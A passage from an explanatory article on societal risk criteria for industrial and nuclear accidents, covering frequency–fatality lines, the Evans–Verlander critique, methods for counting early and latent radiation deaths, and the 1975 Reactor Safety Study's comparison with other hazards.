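| 100 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 20,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

Both lines have to pass through the point at 50 deaths, so the steeper British line is stricter for larger accidents and more lenient for smaller ones. A regulator who chooses a steeper slope to show concern about disasters therefore also allows more accidents with ten deaths, unless they lower the whole line.

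At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the British criterion. Much of this gap comes from comparing reactors with chemical works. For a nuclear-site accident with 100 deaths, Britain has a level of 1 in 100,000 a year and an objective of 1 in 10 million, which equals the Dutch value. The Dutch line is also a little less strict than it looks because, unlike the Dutch limit on individual risk, it counts only early deaths.

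The average American plant of 1975 can be used to test how a line's slope affects the verdict, because its curve also counts early deaths. At ten deaths, its accidents are 30 times rarer than the Dutch line requires. At 100 deaths the plant is exactly on the line, and at 1,000 deaths it fails because its accidents are ten times as frequent as the line allows. The plant would have passed at all three sizes under a line with a slope of 1 and the same value at 100 deaths. The verdict can therefore depend on the slope alone, although the Dutch line was not designed for these plants.

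Britain's criterion also depends on what counts as a single activity. HSE treats all the chemical units that one company controls at one location as one activity, and does the same for a whole cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A 500-kilometre pipeline therefore gets the same allowance as a 50-kilometre one and has to be ten times safer per kilometre. Splitting a site between companies makes the criterion easier to meet. If a works would have an accident that kills 50 people once in 3,000 years on average, its risk would be intolerable, but if two companies each controlled half of that risk, each would have such an accident once in 6,000 years and both would meet the criterion.

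When a developer wants to build new homes near a chemical plant, HSE uses different tests. It advises against most housing where a resident's individual risk would exceed 10 in a million a year and does not object on safety grounds below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it considers the number of people, their vulnerability and how long they would be exposed. HSE treats new housing differently because refusing permission for it is cheap, whereas making a plant safer for existing houses nearby can be very expensive.

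### Are large accidents worse than their death tolls?

A slope of 2 implies a strong preference for avoiding large accidents. The Dutch line allows an accident with 1,000 deaths 10,000 times less often than one with ten deaths. If a regulator took the line as a measure of how bad accidents are, one disaster with 1,000 deaths would be as bad as 10,000 accidents with ten deaths each, which together kill 100,000 people. The line is only a limit, and a regulator with enough money for safety does not have to use it to set priorities. But when a regulator has to choose which of two dangers to reduce first, the steeper line favours preventing the disaster, even if more people die as a result.

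The IAEA observes that society reacts more strongly to several visible deaths in one event than to a larger number in separate events. It also says that society tends to care more about making accidents smaller than about making them rarer, possibly because people can more easily appreciate a smaller accident than a rarer one. This may explain the preference but doesn't justify it, because families lose just as much when people die in separate events.

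A better argument for aversion is that a disaster that kills a large part of a town can also close its schools and businesses and overwhelm its hospitals, and the number of deaths leaves this out. But the steep slope is then a substitute for harms that the analyst could count directly, and it is sometimes a bad substitute. Fukushima, for instance, would not appear on a graph of early deaths from radiation, however steep the line.

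### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that criterion lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023) give the details in a later summary, *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. Because Evans is an author of both, the summary explains the argument but does not provide independent support for it.

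To compare a hazard with a line $C(N)$, they use the largest ratio between the two:

$$v=\max_N\frac{F(N)}{C(N)}$$

The hazard is tolerable if $v$ is 1 or less. The result depends only on the value of $N$ at which the curve is highest relative to the line, which is their first complaint. In the earlier example, with a line of $0.01/N$, the plant with accidents of every size is just tolerable at 0.075 expected deaths a year. A plant that kills 100 people once in 9,000 years has only 0.011 expected deaths a year but fails, because its $v$ is 1.11.

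They consider inconsistency the more serious problem. If two systems are each just tolerable, and an analyst treats them as one and adds their allowances together, the combined system should be just tolerable too, because neither has changed. Evans and Høj give an example in which it isn't. One system kills 10 people once in ten years, and the other kills 100 people once a century. The line for each is $1/N$ a year, and both systems touch it.

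Together they have an allowance of $2/N$. Accidents with at least 10 deaths now happen 0.11 times a year, and the allowance is 0.2. Accidents with 100 deaths happen 0.01 times a year, and the allowance is 0.02. Therefore

$$v=\max\left(\frac{0.11}{0.2},\ \frac{0.01}{0.02}\right)=0.55$$

and the pair seems to have almost half of its allowance to spare. The reason is that the two curves touch their lines in different places. Each system needs its full allowance at one size of accident only, and after the merger each can use what the other left over.

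The error always favours the operator, because two systems that meet their own lines will always meet the combined line, but two that exceed their own lines may meet it as well. If both systems in the example had accidents one and a half times as often, each would be intolerable alone, but together they would pass with a $v$ of about 0.83. If a regulator instead refused to add the allowances and held the pair to the original line of $1/N$, the two original systems would fail together, although each is tolerable alone, because 0.11 is more than 0.1.

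Expected deaths don't behave like this. Each system kills one person a year on average and the pair kills two, however anyone groups them. Evans and Verlander want regulators to keep this property and still allow for aversion to disasters, by minimising *expected disutility*, or average harm. The analyst decides how bad an accident with $n$ deaths is, writes this as $u(n)$, and calculates

$$U=\sum_i f_i\,u(n_i)$$

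If $u(n)=n$, this is the expected number of deaths. If $u(n)$ grows faster than $n$, large accidents count more than in proportion to their death tolls. The crossings and the dam have equal expected deaths, but $u(n)=n^{1.2}$ makes the dam about six times as bad, and $u(n)=n^2$ makes it 10,000 times as bad. A small change in the exponent greatly changes the result, so the regulator would have to defend the exponent in public.

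### Why regulators still draw lines

Expected disutility is hard to use in practice mainly because it needs an explicit weight. HSE says that adding up or comparing risks of this kind may require weights on which there is no general agreement, for instance for a child's death as against an old person's, or for death from a dreaded cause such as cancer. It admits that the F–N method has drawbacks, but has found it helpful "in the absence of much else". It also values the graph for comparing industrial accidents with natural disasters.

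HSE's point about weights is true, but it is a weaker defence than it seems, because a regulator who draws a line with a slope of 2 has also chosen a weight for large accidents, without stating it. IAEA's advice against single numbers is a good reason to publish the whole curve, but not to judge the curve by its worst point, since $v$ is also a single number.

One weakness of expected disutility is that it can depend heavily on the least certain estimates. On a smooth curve through the 1975 reactor figures, accidents with 1,000 or more deaths account for a little over a third of the expected deaths but, with $u(n)=n^2$, about four-fifths of the expected disutility. Nobody had observed such an accident, so most of the total disutility would come from the part of the model with the least evidence. A steep criterion line has the same weakness, but the graph shows which size of accident fails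 the criterion, so an engineer can check the estimate for that size.

The inconsistency also matters less if regulators do not decide a case by a line alone. HSE calls its criteria guidelines that regulators should interpret with common sense. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers chemical sites under Britain's major-accident regulations, describes a policy of not forcing companies to reduce risks that are purely societal. Under this policy, companies should make cheap improvements voluntarily and can leave larger ones until old equipment needs replacing.

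Societal risk still has some legal weight at these sites. Operators in Britain must take safety measures unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and legal guidance in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says this judgement should always reflect the prospect of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". When the government consulted on giving societal risk an explicit role around non-nuclear sites, it needed specialists to advise on the method. HSE's *Societal Risk*, a briefing for these specialists, lists technical questions they had to settle before anyone could develop such a system.

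## Early and latent deaths: how they are estimated and combined

Before analysts can plot a reactor accident on a frequency–fatality curve, they have to decide how many deaths to count. This is easy for an explosion at a chemical works, because nearly everyone it kills dies within days. For a release of radioactive material, analysts estimate early and latent deaths by different methods, and they disagree about how to combine the two estimates.

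### Early deaths

Early deaths come from high doses of radiation. Natural sources give most people two or three thousandths of a sievert a year, while several sieverts within a few days will often kill. (For very high doses, specialists use a different unit, the gray, but for gamma rays one gray equals one sievert.)

Evans, Abrahamson and colleagues (1993), in *Health Effects Models for Nuclear Power Plant Accident Consequence Analysis*, recommend a Weibull function for estimating early deaths. (This Evans is not the critic of criterion lines.) In its usual form, the chance that a dose $D$ kills a person is

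$$P(D)=1-e^{-\ln 2\,(D/D_{50})^{v}}$$

where $D_{50}$ is the dose that kills half of the people who receive it, and $v$ sets the steepness of the curve. Analysts also choose a threshold, often between 1 and 2 sieverts, below which they assume that nobody dies early. With plausible values of 4 sieverts for $D_{50}$ and 5 for $v$, the formula gives:

| Dose | Chance of early death |
|---|---|
| 1 sievert | Less than 0.1% (zero with a threshold) |
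| 2 sieverts | 2% |
| 4 sieverts | 50% |
| 6 sieverts | More than 99% |

If everyone in a village received 2 sieverts instead of 4, early deaths would fall by about 96%. Estimates of early deaths therefore depend heavily on the wind and on how quickly people take shelter or leave.

The number of early deaths also depends on medical care. Evans and colleagues model early deaths from radiation damage to the bone marrow, lungs or gut. For bone marrow damage, they use separate dose-response curves for patients who receive minimal treatment and those who receive supportive treatment, so the same doses would kill more people if an accident overwhelmed the local hospitals.

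### Latent deaths

For latent deaths, analysts usually rely on the *linear no-threshold model*, the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe dose. If $n_j$ people each receive a dose $d_j$, the expected number of latent deaths is

$$L=k\sum_j n_j d_j$$

The sum is the *collective dose*, in person-sieverts, and $k$ is the risk of a fatal cancer per sievert. A common value for $k$ is 0.05, or 5%. The example plant's 900 latent deaths would result from an average dose of 0.018 sieverts among the million residents, because 1,000,000 × 0.018 × 0.05 = 900.

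Under this model, the death toll depends only on the collective dose, however it is distributed among people. Bodanski (2004), in *Nuclear Reactor Accidents*, gives a collective dose of about 2,500 person-sieverts for the 1957 explosion of waste tanks at the Kyshtym nuclear complex in the Urals. At 5% per sievert, that is 125 deaths. The result would be the same if 10,000 people had each received a quarter of a sievert or if 2.5 million people had each received a thousandth of a sievert.

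Much of the evidence for $k$ comes from survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One analysis covered about 86,600 of them. Some 50,000 of these had received more than 0.005 sieverts, and their average dose was 0.2 sieverts, about eleven times the average in the example plant's region. To estimate the risk at lower doses, analysts have to extend a line below the range where the data are informative.

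The added cancer risk may not be proportional to dose. Evans and colleagues recommend linear models for some cancers and linear-quadratic models for others. In a linear-quadratic model, the added risk from a dose $D$ is $\alpha D+\beta D^2$, so the risk per sievert is $\alpha+\beta D$, which shrinks towards $\alpha$ as the dose falls. If the two terms are equal at 1 sievert, the risk per sievert is twice as high at that dose as at very low doses.

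Another approach is to divide the risk per unit of dose at high doses by an assumed factor. Kocher, Apostoaei and colleagues represent the uncertainty in this factor with a probability distribution based on judgement. If the example plant's 900 latent deaths had been calculated from the high-dose risk, a factor of 2 would reduce the estimate to 450.

The value of $k$ has also changed over time. *Improved Methods for Incorporating Risk in Decision Making* (Clausen, Fraley and Denning, 1980) estimates the cancer risk to workers at an average nuclear plant, whose routine exposure totals 1,000 person-rem (10 person-sieverts) a year. Its figures imply about 0.2 deaths per year of operation, or a $k$ of 2% per sievert. With a $k$ of 5%, the same exposure would cause 0.5 deaths.

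### An accident with few early deaths

The two methods can give very different tolls for the same accident. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study describes an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor per year. It estimates that 170 of the 10 million people who might receive some radiation would develop latent cancers each year, compared with 17,000 cancers a year normally. These appear to be fatal cancers, because 17,000 in 10 million is close to the U.S. cancer death rate.

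Most of the cancers would occur over a few decades. If the rate stayed at 170 a year for 30 years, the total would be 5,100. The study estimates the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at only 1 in 3 million a year, so an accident at the 1 in a million level should cause fewer than ten early deaths. Analysts can rank accidents by either toll, so the early and latent figures may not describe exactly the same accident, but the latent toll is clearly much larger.

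As with the example plant, doctors could not identify the victims, and even the overall increase would be hard to detect. Among 10 million people, about 17,000 would normally die of cancer each year. Chance alone would change that number by about 130 (the square root of 17,000), so 170 extra deaths would be hard to notice in a single year. Over 30 years, random variation would be too small to hide 5,100 deaths added to the normal 510,000, but a small change in smoking or cancer treatment could still hide this 1% increase.

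The study expected only one delayed effect to be visible after the largest accidents, an increase in small lumps on the thyroid gland, with 1,400 more cases a year than the normal 8,000. These lumps are treatable and rarely have serious consequences.

Latent deaths outnumber early deaths by even more when averaged over all possible accidents. Clausen and colleagues cite the study's estimate of 0.003 early deaths a year for 100 plants, which agrees with the rough calculation from its individual-risk figure. They give 0.07 latent deaths a year, but point out that the study had divided the total by 30. Multiplying by 30 gives 2.1 latent deaths a year, about 700 times the number of early deaths.

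This probably explains the puzzling table in the study's summary, which gives 2 deaths and 20 injuries a year from 100 reactors. Clausen and colleagues' latent figures, multiplied by 30, come to 2.1 deaths and 21 illnesses. If this is the explanation, the table lists cancers that would develop over decades alongside deaths and injuries from cars and falls, without labeling the difference.

### How distance changes the two tolls

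Clausen and colleagues report that an individual's risk of early death falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 1.7 miles from the reactor. The risk at ten miles is therefore about 1/200 of the risk at one mile. They also cite a 1976 thesis in which Maekawa estimated that 80% of the societal risk of early death falls within five miles.

The risk of latent death falls much more slowly with distance. Using the German Risk Study, an assessment of reactor accidents from the late 1970s, Clausen and colleagues find that it varies roughly as $1/r^{0.85}$, where $r$ is the distance. Going from one mile to ten reduces the risk by a factor of only seven.

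The number of people living at a given distance matters too. If people live evenly across the land, the number in a ring one mile wide grows in proportion to $r$. The latent deaths in each ring then vary as

$$r\times\frac{1}{r^{0.85}}=r^{0.15}$$

so each ring has slightly *more* latent deaths than the ring inside it. Doubling the radius of the study area would multiply the total by about 2.2. This can't continue forever, because the plume eventually thins out and the land ends, but it means that an analyst who stops at 50 miles may leave out most of the latent deaths. An analyst who stops at the same distance would count nearly all the early ones.

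### Accidents with more early deaths

Early deaths sometimes outnumber latent deaths. In 1982, Sandia National Laboratories calculated the consequences of severe accidents at American reactors for the NRC. The table below uses figures from CCNR's *Figures From The CRAC-2 Report*, which lists the peak results for each reactor.

| Reactor | Peak early deaths | Peak cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Salem 1, New Jersey | 100,000 | 40,000 |
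| Waterford 3, Louisiana | 96,000 | 9,000 |
| Indian Point 3, New York | 50,000 | 14,000 |
| Calvert Cliffs 1, Maryland | 5,600 | 23,000 |
| North Anna 1, Virginia | 1,800 | 29,000 |

CCNR is a Canadian group that campaigns on nuclear safety, and its copy contains errors, such as placing Vicksburg in Massachusetts instead of Mississippi. Its figures are therefore weaker evidence than Sandia's own tables would be. The pattern is still plausible, because if a dense plume gives 6 sieverts to a city district, nearly everyone there dies early, before cancer can develop, while the distant suburbs receive a much lower dose.

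Adding the columns together would be a mistake, because the two peaks may come from different weather. Early deaths may peak when most of the radioactive material falls on one city, and cancer deaths when it spreads across several states. For Salem, the sum of 140,000 is an upper limit on the deaths from a single accident on these figures, and even the worst accident might kill fewer. The peaks also don't measure how likely the accidents are.

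### Five ways to count the example plant's deaths

The example plant's accident kills 100 people early and 900 later. To see how each way of counting affects a comparison, suppose a second plant has accidents just as often, each killing 200 people early and nobody later.

| Method | Early part | Latent part | Total | Latent share | Second plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate figures | 100 | 900 | None | Not applicable | 200 and 0 |
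| Plain sum | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 90% | 200 |
| Latent deaths divided by 30 | 100 | 30 | 130 | 23% | 200 |
| Early deaths plus latent deaths per year | 100 | 30 a year | 130 | 23% | 200 |
| Life-years lost | 4,000 | 13,500 | 17,500 | 77% | 8,000 |

The example plant is five times as dangerous as the second plant by the plain sum of early and latent deaths, about twice as dangerous by life-years lost, and two-thirds as dangerous if each latent death counts as a thirtieth of an early death. All three comparisons use the same deaths and the same accident frequency.

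Reporting the figures separately, as the NRC does with its two health objectives, lets readers apply their own weights. They would judge the example plant worse than the other only if they gave nine latent deaths more weight than one early death. This method is the safest, but anyone who must choose which of the two plants to close still needs a weight.

Each of the two rows has a total of 130, but for different reasons. In one, an analyst has judged a latent death to be a thirtieth as bad as an early one. In the other, the 900 latent deaths are spread over 30 years, and an analyst has added one year of them to the total for early deaths without judging how bad a latent death is by comparison.

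That sum adds deaths to deaths per year. If the latent deaths began at once and were spread evenly over 30 years, 130 people would die in the first year and 30 more in each of the next 29. Clausen and colleagues object to dividing the latent deaths by 30 because it would hide most of the yearly deaths in a country with many plants. A country with 1,000 plants like the example plant would have about one accident a year. After several decades, each year would bring 100 early deaths and 900 latent deaths, 30 from each of 30 past accidents.

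Deaths per year are still useful for comparing a single accident with the normal number of cancers, as NRC did when it compared 170 a year from an accident with the normal 17,000. But they should not be added to early deaths.

### Life-years and loss of life expectancy

The figure of 17,500 life-years is based on an assumed average loss of 40 years for each early death and 15 years for each latent cancer death. These values are illustrative, but their ratio is close to the one Clausen and colleagues take from a 1977 analysis by Davis, who found that latent deaths shorten life by about a third as much as immediate deaths.

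*Loss of life expectancy* is the average time by which a hazard shortens life. Each year the example plant operates, it causes an expected loss of 17.5 life-years, or about nine minutes for each of the million residents. For an average neighbour, the expected loss is more than three and a half hours, nearly all of it from the risk of early death. The measure can combine early and latent deaths but, like individual risk, it depends on which people an analyst averages over.

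Using life-years as the common scale has an advantage over counting deaths. Everyone dies eventually, so a hazard can only change when and how people die. Records of deaths may show that a population lost 13,500 years of life without showing whether 900 people lost 15 years each or 9,000 people lost 18 months each. Counting deaths would make the second case look ten times worse, although the same number of life-years is lost in both.

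Life-years also give less weight to the death of a 70-year-old than to the death of a 30-year-old, a judgement many people reject. They leave out non-fatal cancers and the illness before a cancer death, unless the analyst adds them separately. Clausen and colleagues warn against using life-years and deaths in the same score, because this counts the same harm twice.

A worked example uses Davis's ratio to weight an early death at $1 million and a latent death at $300,000. With these weights, the early deaths from one plant cost an average of $30 a year and the latent deaths $6,300. The weights are only illustrative, but moderate changes to them would not close a gap this large.

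### Where a factor of 30 could come from

Kinchin and Levine, two specialists in nuclear safety, proposed dividing latent deaths by 30 before comparing them with early deaths. Griesmeyer and Okrent review Kinchin's 1979 criteria, along with other proposals, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*. For the factor of 30, Levine cited Litai's *A risk comparison methodology for the assessment of acceptable risk*, a 1980 MIT doctoral thesis co-advised by Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study.

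Lost life-years can account for a factor of about 3. Some of the remaining factor of 10 could come from *discounting*, which means giving a harm less weight the later it occurs. At 5% a year, a death 20 years away counts for about 38% of a death today, and a death 30 years away for about 23%.

Latent deaths from one accident occur over many years, so Clausen and colleagues average the discount over all of them. If the first cancer deaths come after a delay of $d$ years and continue for $p$ years, a latent death has a weight of

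$$W=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{(1+r)^{i+d}}$$

where $r$ is the discount rate and an early death has a weight of 1. With a rate of 5%, a delay of 15 years and deaths over the following 25, $W$ is 0.27. This is a factor of 3.7. Multiplying it by 3 for lost life-years gives 11, which leaves a factor of almost 3 unexplained.

Even this calculation is too generous to the factor of 30, because it discounts the delay before a latent death but not the years of life that an early victim loses. Someone who dies today at 40 loses the years until 80, and the last of them is also far in the future. An analyst who discounts life-years should treat every lost year in the same way. With losses of 40 and 15 years, this gives:

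| Discount rate | Weight $W$ of a latent death | Latent deaths equal to one early death, by discounted life-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| 3% | 0.45 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 15 |

At a 5% discount rate, one early death therefore equals about six latent deaths, which leaves a factor of five in the ratio of 30 unexplained. Discounting alone would produce that ratio only at a rate of about 14% a year. The example plant is slightly safer than the second plant if a latent death counts for one-eleventh of an early death, but more dangerous if it counts for one-sixth.

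The rest of the factor must come from something else, possibly that people mind a sudden disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths. Clausen and colleagues note that latent deaths lack many features of a catastrophe. But people also dread cancer, which would justify giving latent deaths more weight.

Another way to set the weight is to infer it from the risks that people already live with. Griesmeyer and Okrent are sceptical of this method because it works only if people understood and accepted past risks. They think neither condition is generally true.

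Using the factor to allow for doubts about the linear no-threshold model would also be wrong. If low doses are less harmful than analysts assume, the estimate of 900 deaths is too high and should come down. Reducing the importance of each death would apply the same correction to latent deaths from high doses, where the evidence is better, and readers would not know about the correction.

For the reactors in the 1975 study, latent deaths would still outnumber early deaths after applying the factor. Dividing the 2.1 latent deaths a year by 30 gives 0.07, which is 23 times the early deaths. The factor matters more for plants like the example plant, where latent deaths are only nine times early deaths.

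### Whether later deaths should count for less

Clausen and colleagues leave the discount rate open and note that some people strongly object to discounting deaths at all. A common argument for discounting is that money invested today can save more lives later. If a regulator can prevent one death now, or invest the same money and prevent two in 20 years, it seems wasteful to ignore the second option.

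Discounting costs but not deaths can also give a regulator a reason to postpone every safety measure indefinitely. If measures always cost the same per life saved, saving a life next year will always look cheaper than saving one this year.

Both arguments are about how to spend money over time. They don't show that a later death is less bad for the person who dies or for their family. If a chemical company causes a cancer death in 2050, the victim gains nothing from money that someone could have invested in 2026, unless someone did invest it and spent the proceeds on saving lives. It is better to discount the money and report the number and dates of deaths separately.

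Discounting also gives absurd results over long periods. At 5% a year, one death today outweighs 100 deaths a century from now and equals about 39 billion deaths in 500 years. Clausen and colleagues see the choice of rate as a particular problem for underground disposal of nuclear waste, where any deaths could be very far in the future.

Most people who die latent deaths from a reactor accident are already alive when it happens. Many people would rather face a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in 30 years than the same chance of dying this week. This preference is reasonable, but much of it comes from wanting to live the 30 years in between, which counting life-years lost already takes into account. Justifying a large additional discount for later deaths would require evidence that people still prefer the later death after allowing for the extra years of life.

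Medical progress is another common reason to give later deaths less weight. If doctors learn to cure half of the cancers that would otherwise be fatal, the example plant's accident would cause 450 latent deaths instead of 900. Analysts can include the assumed cure rate in the estimate, where others can challenge it, rather than hiding it in a discount rate.

A report that discounts deaths should therefore also give the undiscounted number. A discount rate of 5% would reduce the 900 latent deaths to the equivalent of 244, and without the original figure readers could not tell that nearly three-quarters of the deaths had been removed because they occur later.

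### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Estimates of latent deaths depend heavily on whom analysts include. At Chernobyl in 1986, two workers died from the explosion, and 28 more died of acute radiation sickness within months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, estimated that cancer caused by the radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people.

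The World Health Organization's 2006 report added about 5,000 deaths among several million people in less contaminated parts of the three countries. The same year, Cardis and colleagues estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists later estimated the worldwide total at about 27,000, excluding thyroid cancer.

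Much of the difference between 4,000 and 27,000 deaths comes from counting more people who received smaller doses. The Forum's figure implies a risk of about 1 in 150 for each person it covers. If Cardis and colleagues are right about Europe as a whole, the 7,000 deaths beyond the WHO's 9,000 would be spread over more than 500 million people, a risk of roughly 1 in 80,000 each. The comparison is rough because the teams used different models.

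How analysts weight the deaths makes at least as much difference. If each latent death counts as one-thirtieth of an early death, the Forum's estimate and the 30 early deaths give a total of 163. Adding the 30 early deaths to Gronlund's estimate without weighting gives 27,030, more than 160 times as high.

At Fukushima, where radiation caused no early deaths, researchers disagreed about how long the exposure would last. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson (2012) estimated 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. Beyea, Lyman and von Hippel (2013) thought the number was probably closer to 1,000, largely because contaminated land would expose people to radiation for many years.

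These estimates are model predictions, and they are compatible with the expectation that Japanese cancer rates will not measurably rise. Cancer kills more than 300,000 people a year in Japan, so even 1,000 extra deaths over several decades would be far too few to detect in cancer statistics.

### Tiny doses and the order of May 2025

In 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends dose limits, advised against calculating cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses across large populations. In 2012 the UN's scientific committee on radiation gave similar advice for doses at or below natural background levels.

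The bodies' main concern is uncertainty. Nobody has measured the cancer risk from a ten-thousandth of a sievert, and multiplying a guessed risk by 500 million people produces a large number that looks like a finding. But the bodies don't claim that such doses are harmless. An analyst who leaves these doses out of a total is in effect guessing that they kill nobody.

It would be better to publish the deaths by dose range. A reader who trusts the linear no-threshold model could then add up all the ranges, and one who doesn't could count only the deaths from doses above 0.1 sievert. Giving the collective dose in each range would also let later analysts update the death toll when the estimate of $k$ changes.

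In the United States, the model is under political pressure. In a May 2025 order, President Trump called it flawed and told the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the model, along with the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". He also told the NRC to consider fixed dose limits. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright moved to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule at his department, which regulates radiation at its own sites. The NRC's deadline for final rules is November 2026.

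A new dose limit would not by itself require analysts to estimate deaths differently. But if they adopted a threshold of 0.1 sieverts, below which they predicted no latent deaths, and each of the million residents near the example plant received 0.018 sieverts, predicted latent deaths would fall from 900 to zero. The plant's simple sum of early and latent deaths would fall from 1,000 to 100, although its accidents would release the same amount of radioactive material.

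## The 1975 comparison of reactors with other hazards

The Reactor Safety Study's comparison of reactors with other hazards left out latent deaths. In the executive summary, NRC plotted the predicted risk from 100 reactors alongside the risks from fires, explosions, toxic chemical releases, dam failures, air crashes, earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes and meteorites. The reactor curve appears on two frequency–fatality graphs, one for accidents that people cause and one for natural disasters, and is far below every other curve except the one for meteorites. The team concluded that non-nuclear events were "about 10,000 times more likely to produce large numbers of fatalities".

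In a third graph, which compares property damage, the team put the reactors' advantage at a factor of only about 1,000. The damage includes the cost of moving people off contaminated land, cleaning the land, and keeping contaminated food and water away from people. An accident can impose all of these costs without killing anyone quickly. Readers could see from the two ratios alone that the size of the reactors' advantage depends on which harm is measured.

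The ratio of 10,000 also depends on how many other hazards are counted, because it appears to compare the reactors with all of them combined. If ten hazards are each 1,000 times as likely as reactors to cause a disaster, together they are 10,000 times as likely. Adding ten more such hazards would double the ratio, even though the reactors would be no safer.

### The footnote

In a footnote to the ratio, the team explained that the graphs count only people who would die soon after a reactor accident. They did this "to provide a consistent comparison" with the other hazards, which kill within the same period. They added that other accidents can also have long-term effects on health, but that nobody had the data to compare these effects.

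This is partly fair. The team couldn't plot figures that didn't exist, and a graph that included latent deaths for reactors alone would also have been lopsided. But a rule applied to every hazard can still favour one of them if it leaves out most of that hazard's harm and little of the others'. If someone compared smoking with car crashes by counting only deaths within a week of the first cigarette or the crash, smoking would look almost harmless.

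For the reactors, counting only early deaths left out about 700 latent deaths for every early death included. The study's 1 in a million accident would probably kill fewer than ten people quickly and about 5,100 through cancer. The graphs start at ten deaths, so they omit this accident, but it would appear far to the right if they counted all deaths. Across 100 plants, accidents with at least 1,000 deaths would then happen at least once in 10,000 years, instead of once in a million years. A ratio of 10,000 between the frequencies of other hazards and reactor accidents would fall to 100 or less, unless the curves for the other hazards also rose.

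Reactors still look safe on the study's own estimates after this correction. The table compares the study's yearly death tolls for four other hazards, mostly from 1969, with its predictions for 100 reactors.

| Hazard | Deaths a year in the United States |
|---|---|
| Air travel | 1,778 |
| Lightning | 160 |
| Hurricanes | 93 |
| Tornadoes | 91 |
| 100 reactors, early and latent deaths (predicted) | About 2 |
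| 100 reactors, early deaths only (predicted) | 0.003 |

Lightning kills about 80 times as many people as the reactors if latent deaths are counted, and more than 50,000 times as many if they are not. If the reactor estimates were too low by a factor of 100, reactors would kill more people than lightning with latent deaths included, but lightning would still kill more than 500 times as many without them.

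The team did discuss latent deaths in the summary's opening pages, but they compared cancers from reactor accidents only with the normal number of cancers in the population. They compared early deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from disasters, a much smaller number. They had calculated enough to draw a second reactor curve that included all deaths, and could have labelled it to show that it counted deaths differently from the disaster curves.

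### Predictions beside records

The air-crash and reactor curves look alike on the graphs, but the first summarises crashes that happened, while the second summarises estimates for accidents that had never happened, at plants that included some not yet built. The team stated openly that it had to estimate the reactor risks because there was nothing to measure.

In notes below the graphs, the team estimated that their reactor probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 5 either way. For the largest recorded disaster of each other kind, they thought the probability could be up to 5 times higher or 20 times lower than their figure. They therefore claimed to know the frequency of reactor accidents nobody had seen at least as well as the frequency of the worst disasters on record.

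The factors for the other hazards have a natural statistical explanation. If a disaster has happened once in a century, the usual 90% confidence interval for its true average runs from about 0.05 to 4.7 per century, or roughly a twentieth to five times the observed rate. If it has never happened, statistics can give only an upper limit. Reactors of the types studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel, which rules out, with 95% confidence, a frequency above about 1 in 67 a year. The study's estimate was 1 in 20,000, and the difference between the two figures came entirely from its model.

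### Where the comparison came from

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the study in 1972. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975 and published the final version. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes what AEC leaders wanted from the study. Wellock, the NRC's historian, draws on a notebook that an AEC official kept at the time.

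In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not publish, raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, largely because reactors had become larger. Both studies described how bad an accident could be without a credible estimate of how likely it was. The AEC's general manager hoped that the 1975 study would "bury" the 1957 one.

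One commissioner, James Ramey, was drawn to the project's value for public relations. He added a section comparing nuclear with non-nuclear risks, in the style of the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had proposed in 1969 to answer "How safe is safe enough?" by comparing technologies. According to Wellock, this section became the executive summary.

The sponsors' wish for publicity doesn't make the comparison wrong, but the history helps explain why the summary opened with the ratio of 10,000 rather than with what Wellock considers the study's real surprise. Regulators had long assumed that the chance of a serious accident was one in a million. The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, and traced much of the risk to small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, rather than to the spectacular pipe breaks that designers had planned for. Engineers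 could use this finding, but it was unhelpful for reassuring people about reactor safety.

### The Lewis review

In July 1977, after a long dispute about the study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it and others had done neither. They published their findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

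Lewis and colleagues called the study a conscientious and honest effort and judged its basic method sound. Rasmussen's team had used *event trees*, which start from a mishap such as a burst pipe and trace what could follow, and *fault trees*, which start from a failure such as a loss of cooling and trace what could have caused it. With a failure rate for each part, an analyst can use these trees to estimate how often the core would melt. Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to use the method more widely where there was adequate data, and to encourage similar assessments of other ways to generate electricity.

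The reviewers objected to the numbers. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty in it. They thought the team's uncertainty factor of 5 was too small, but declined to offer a replacement.

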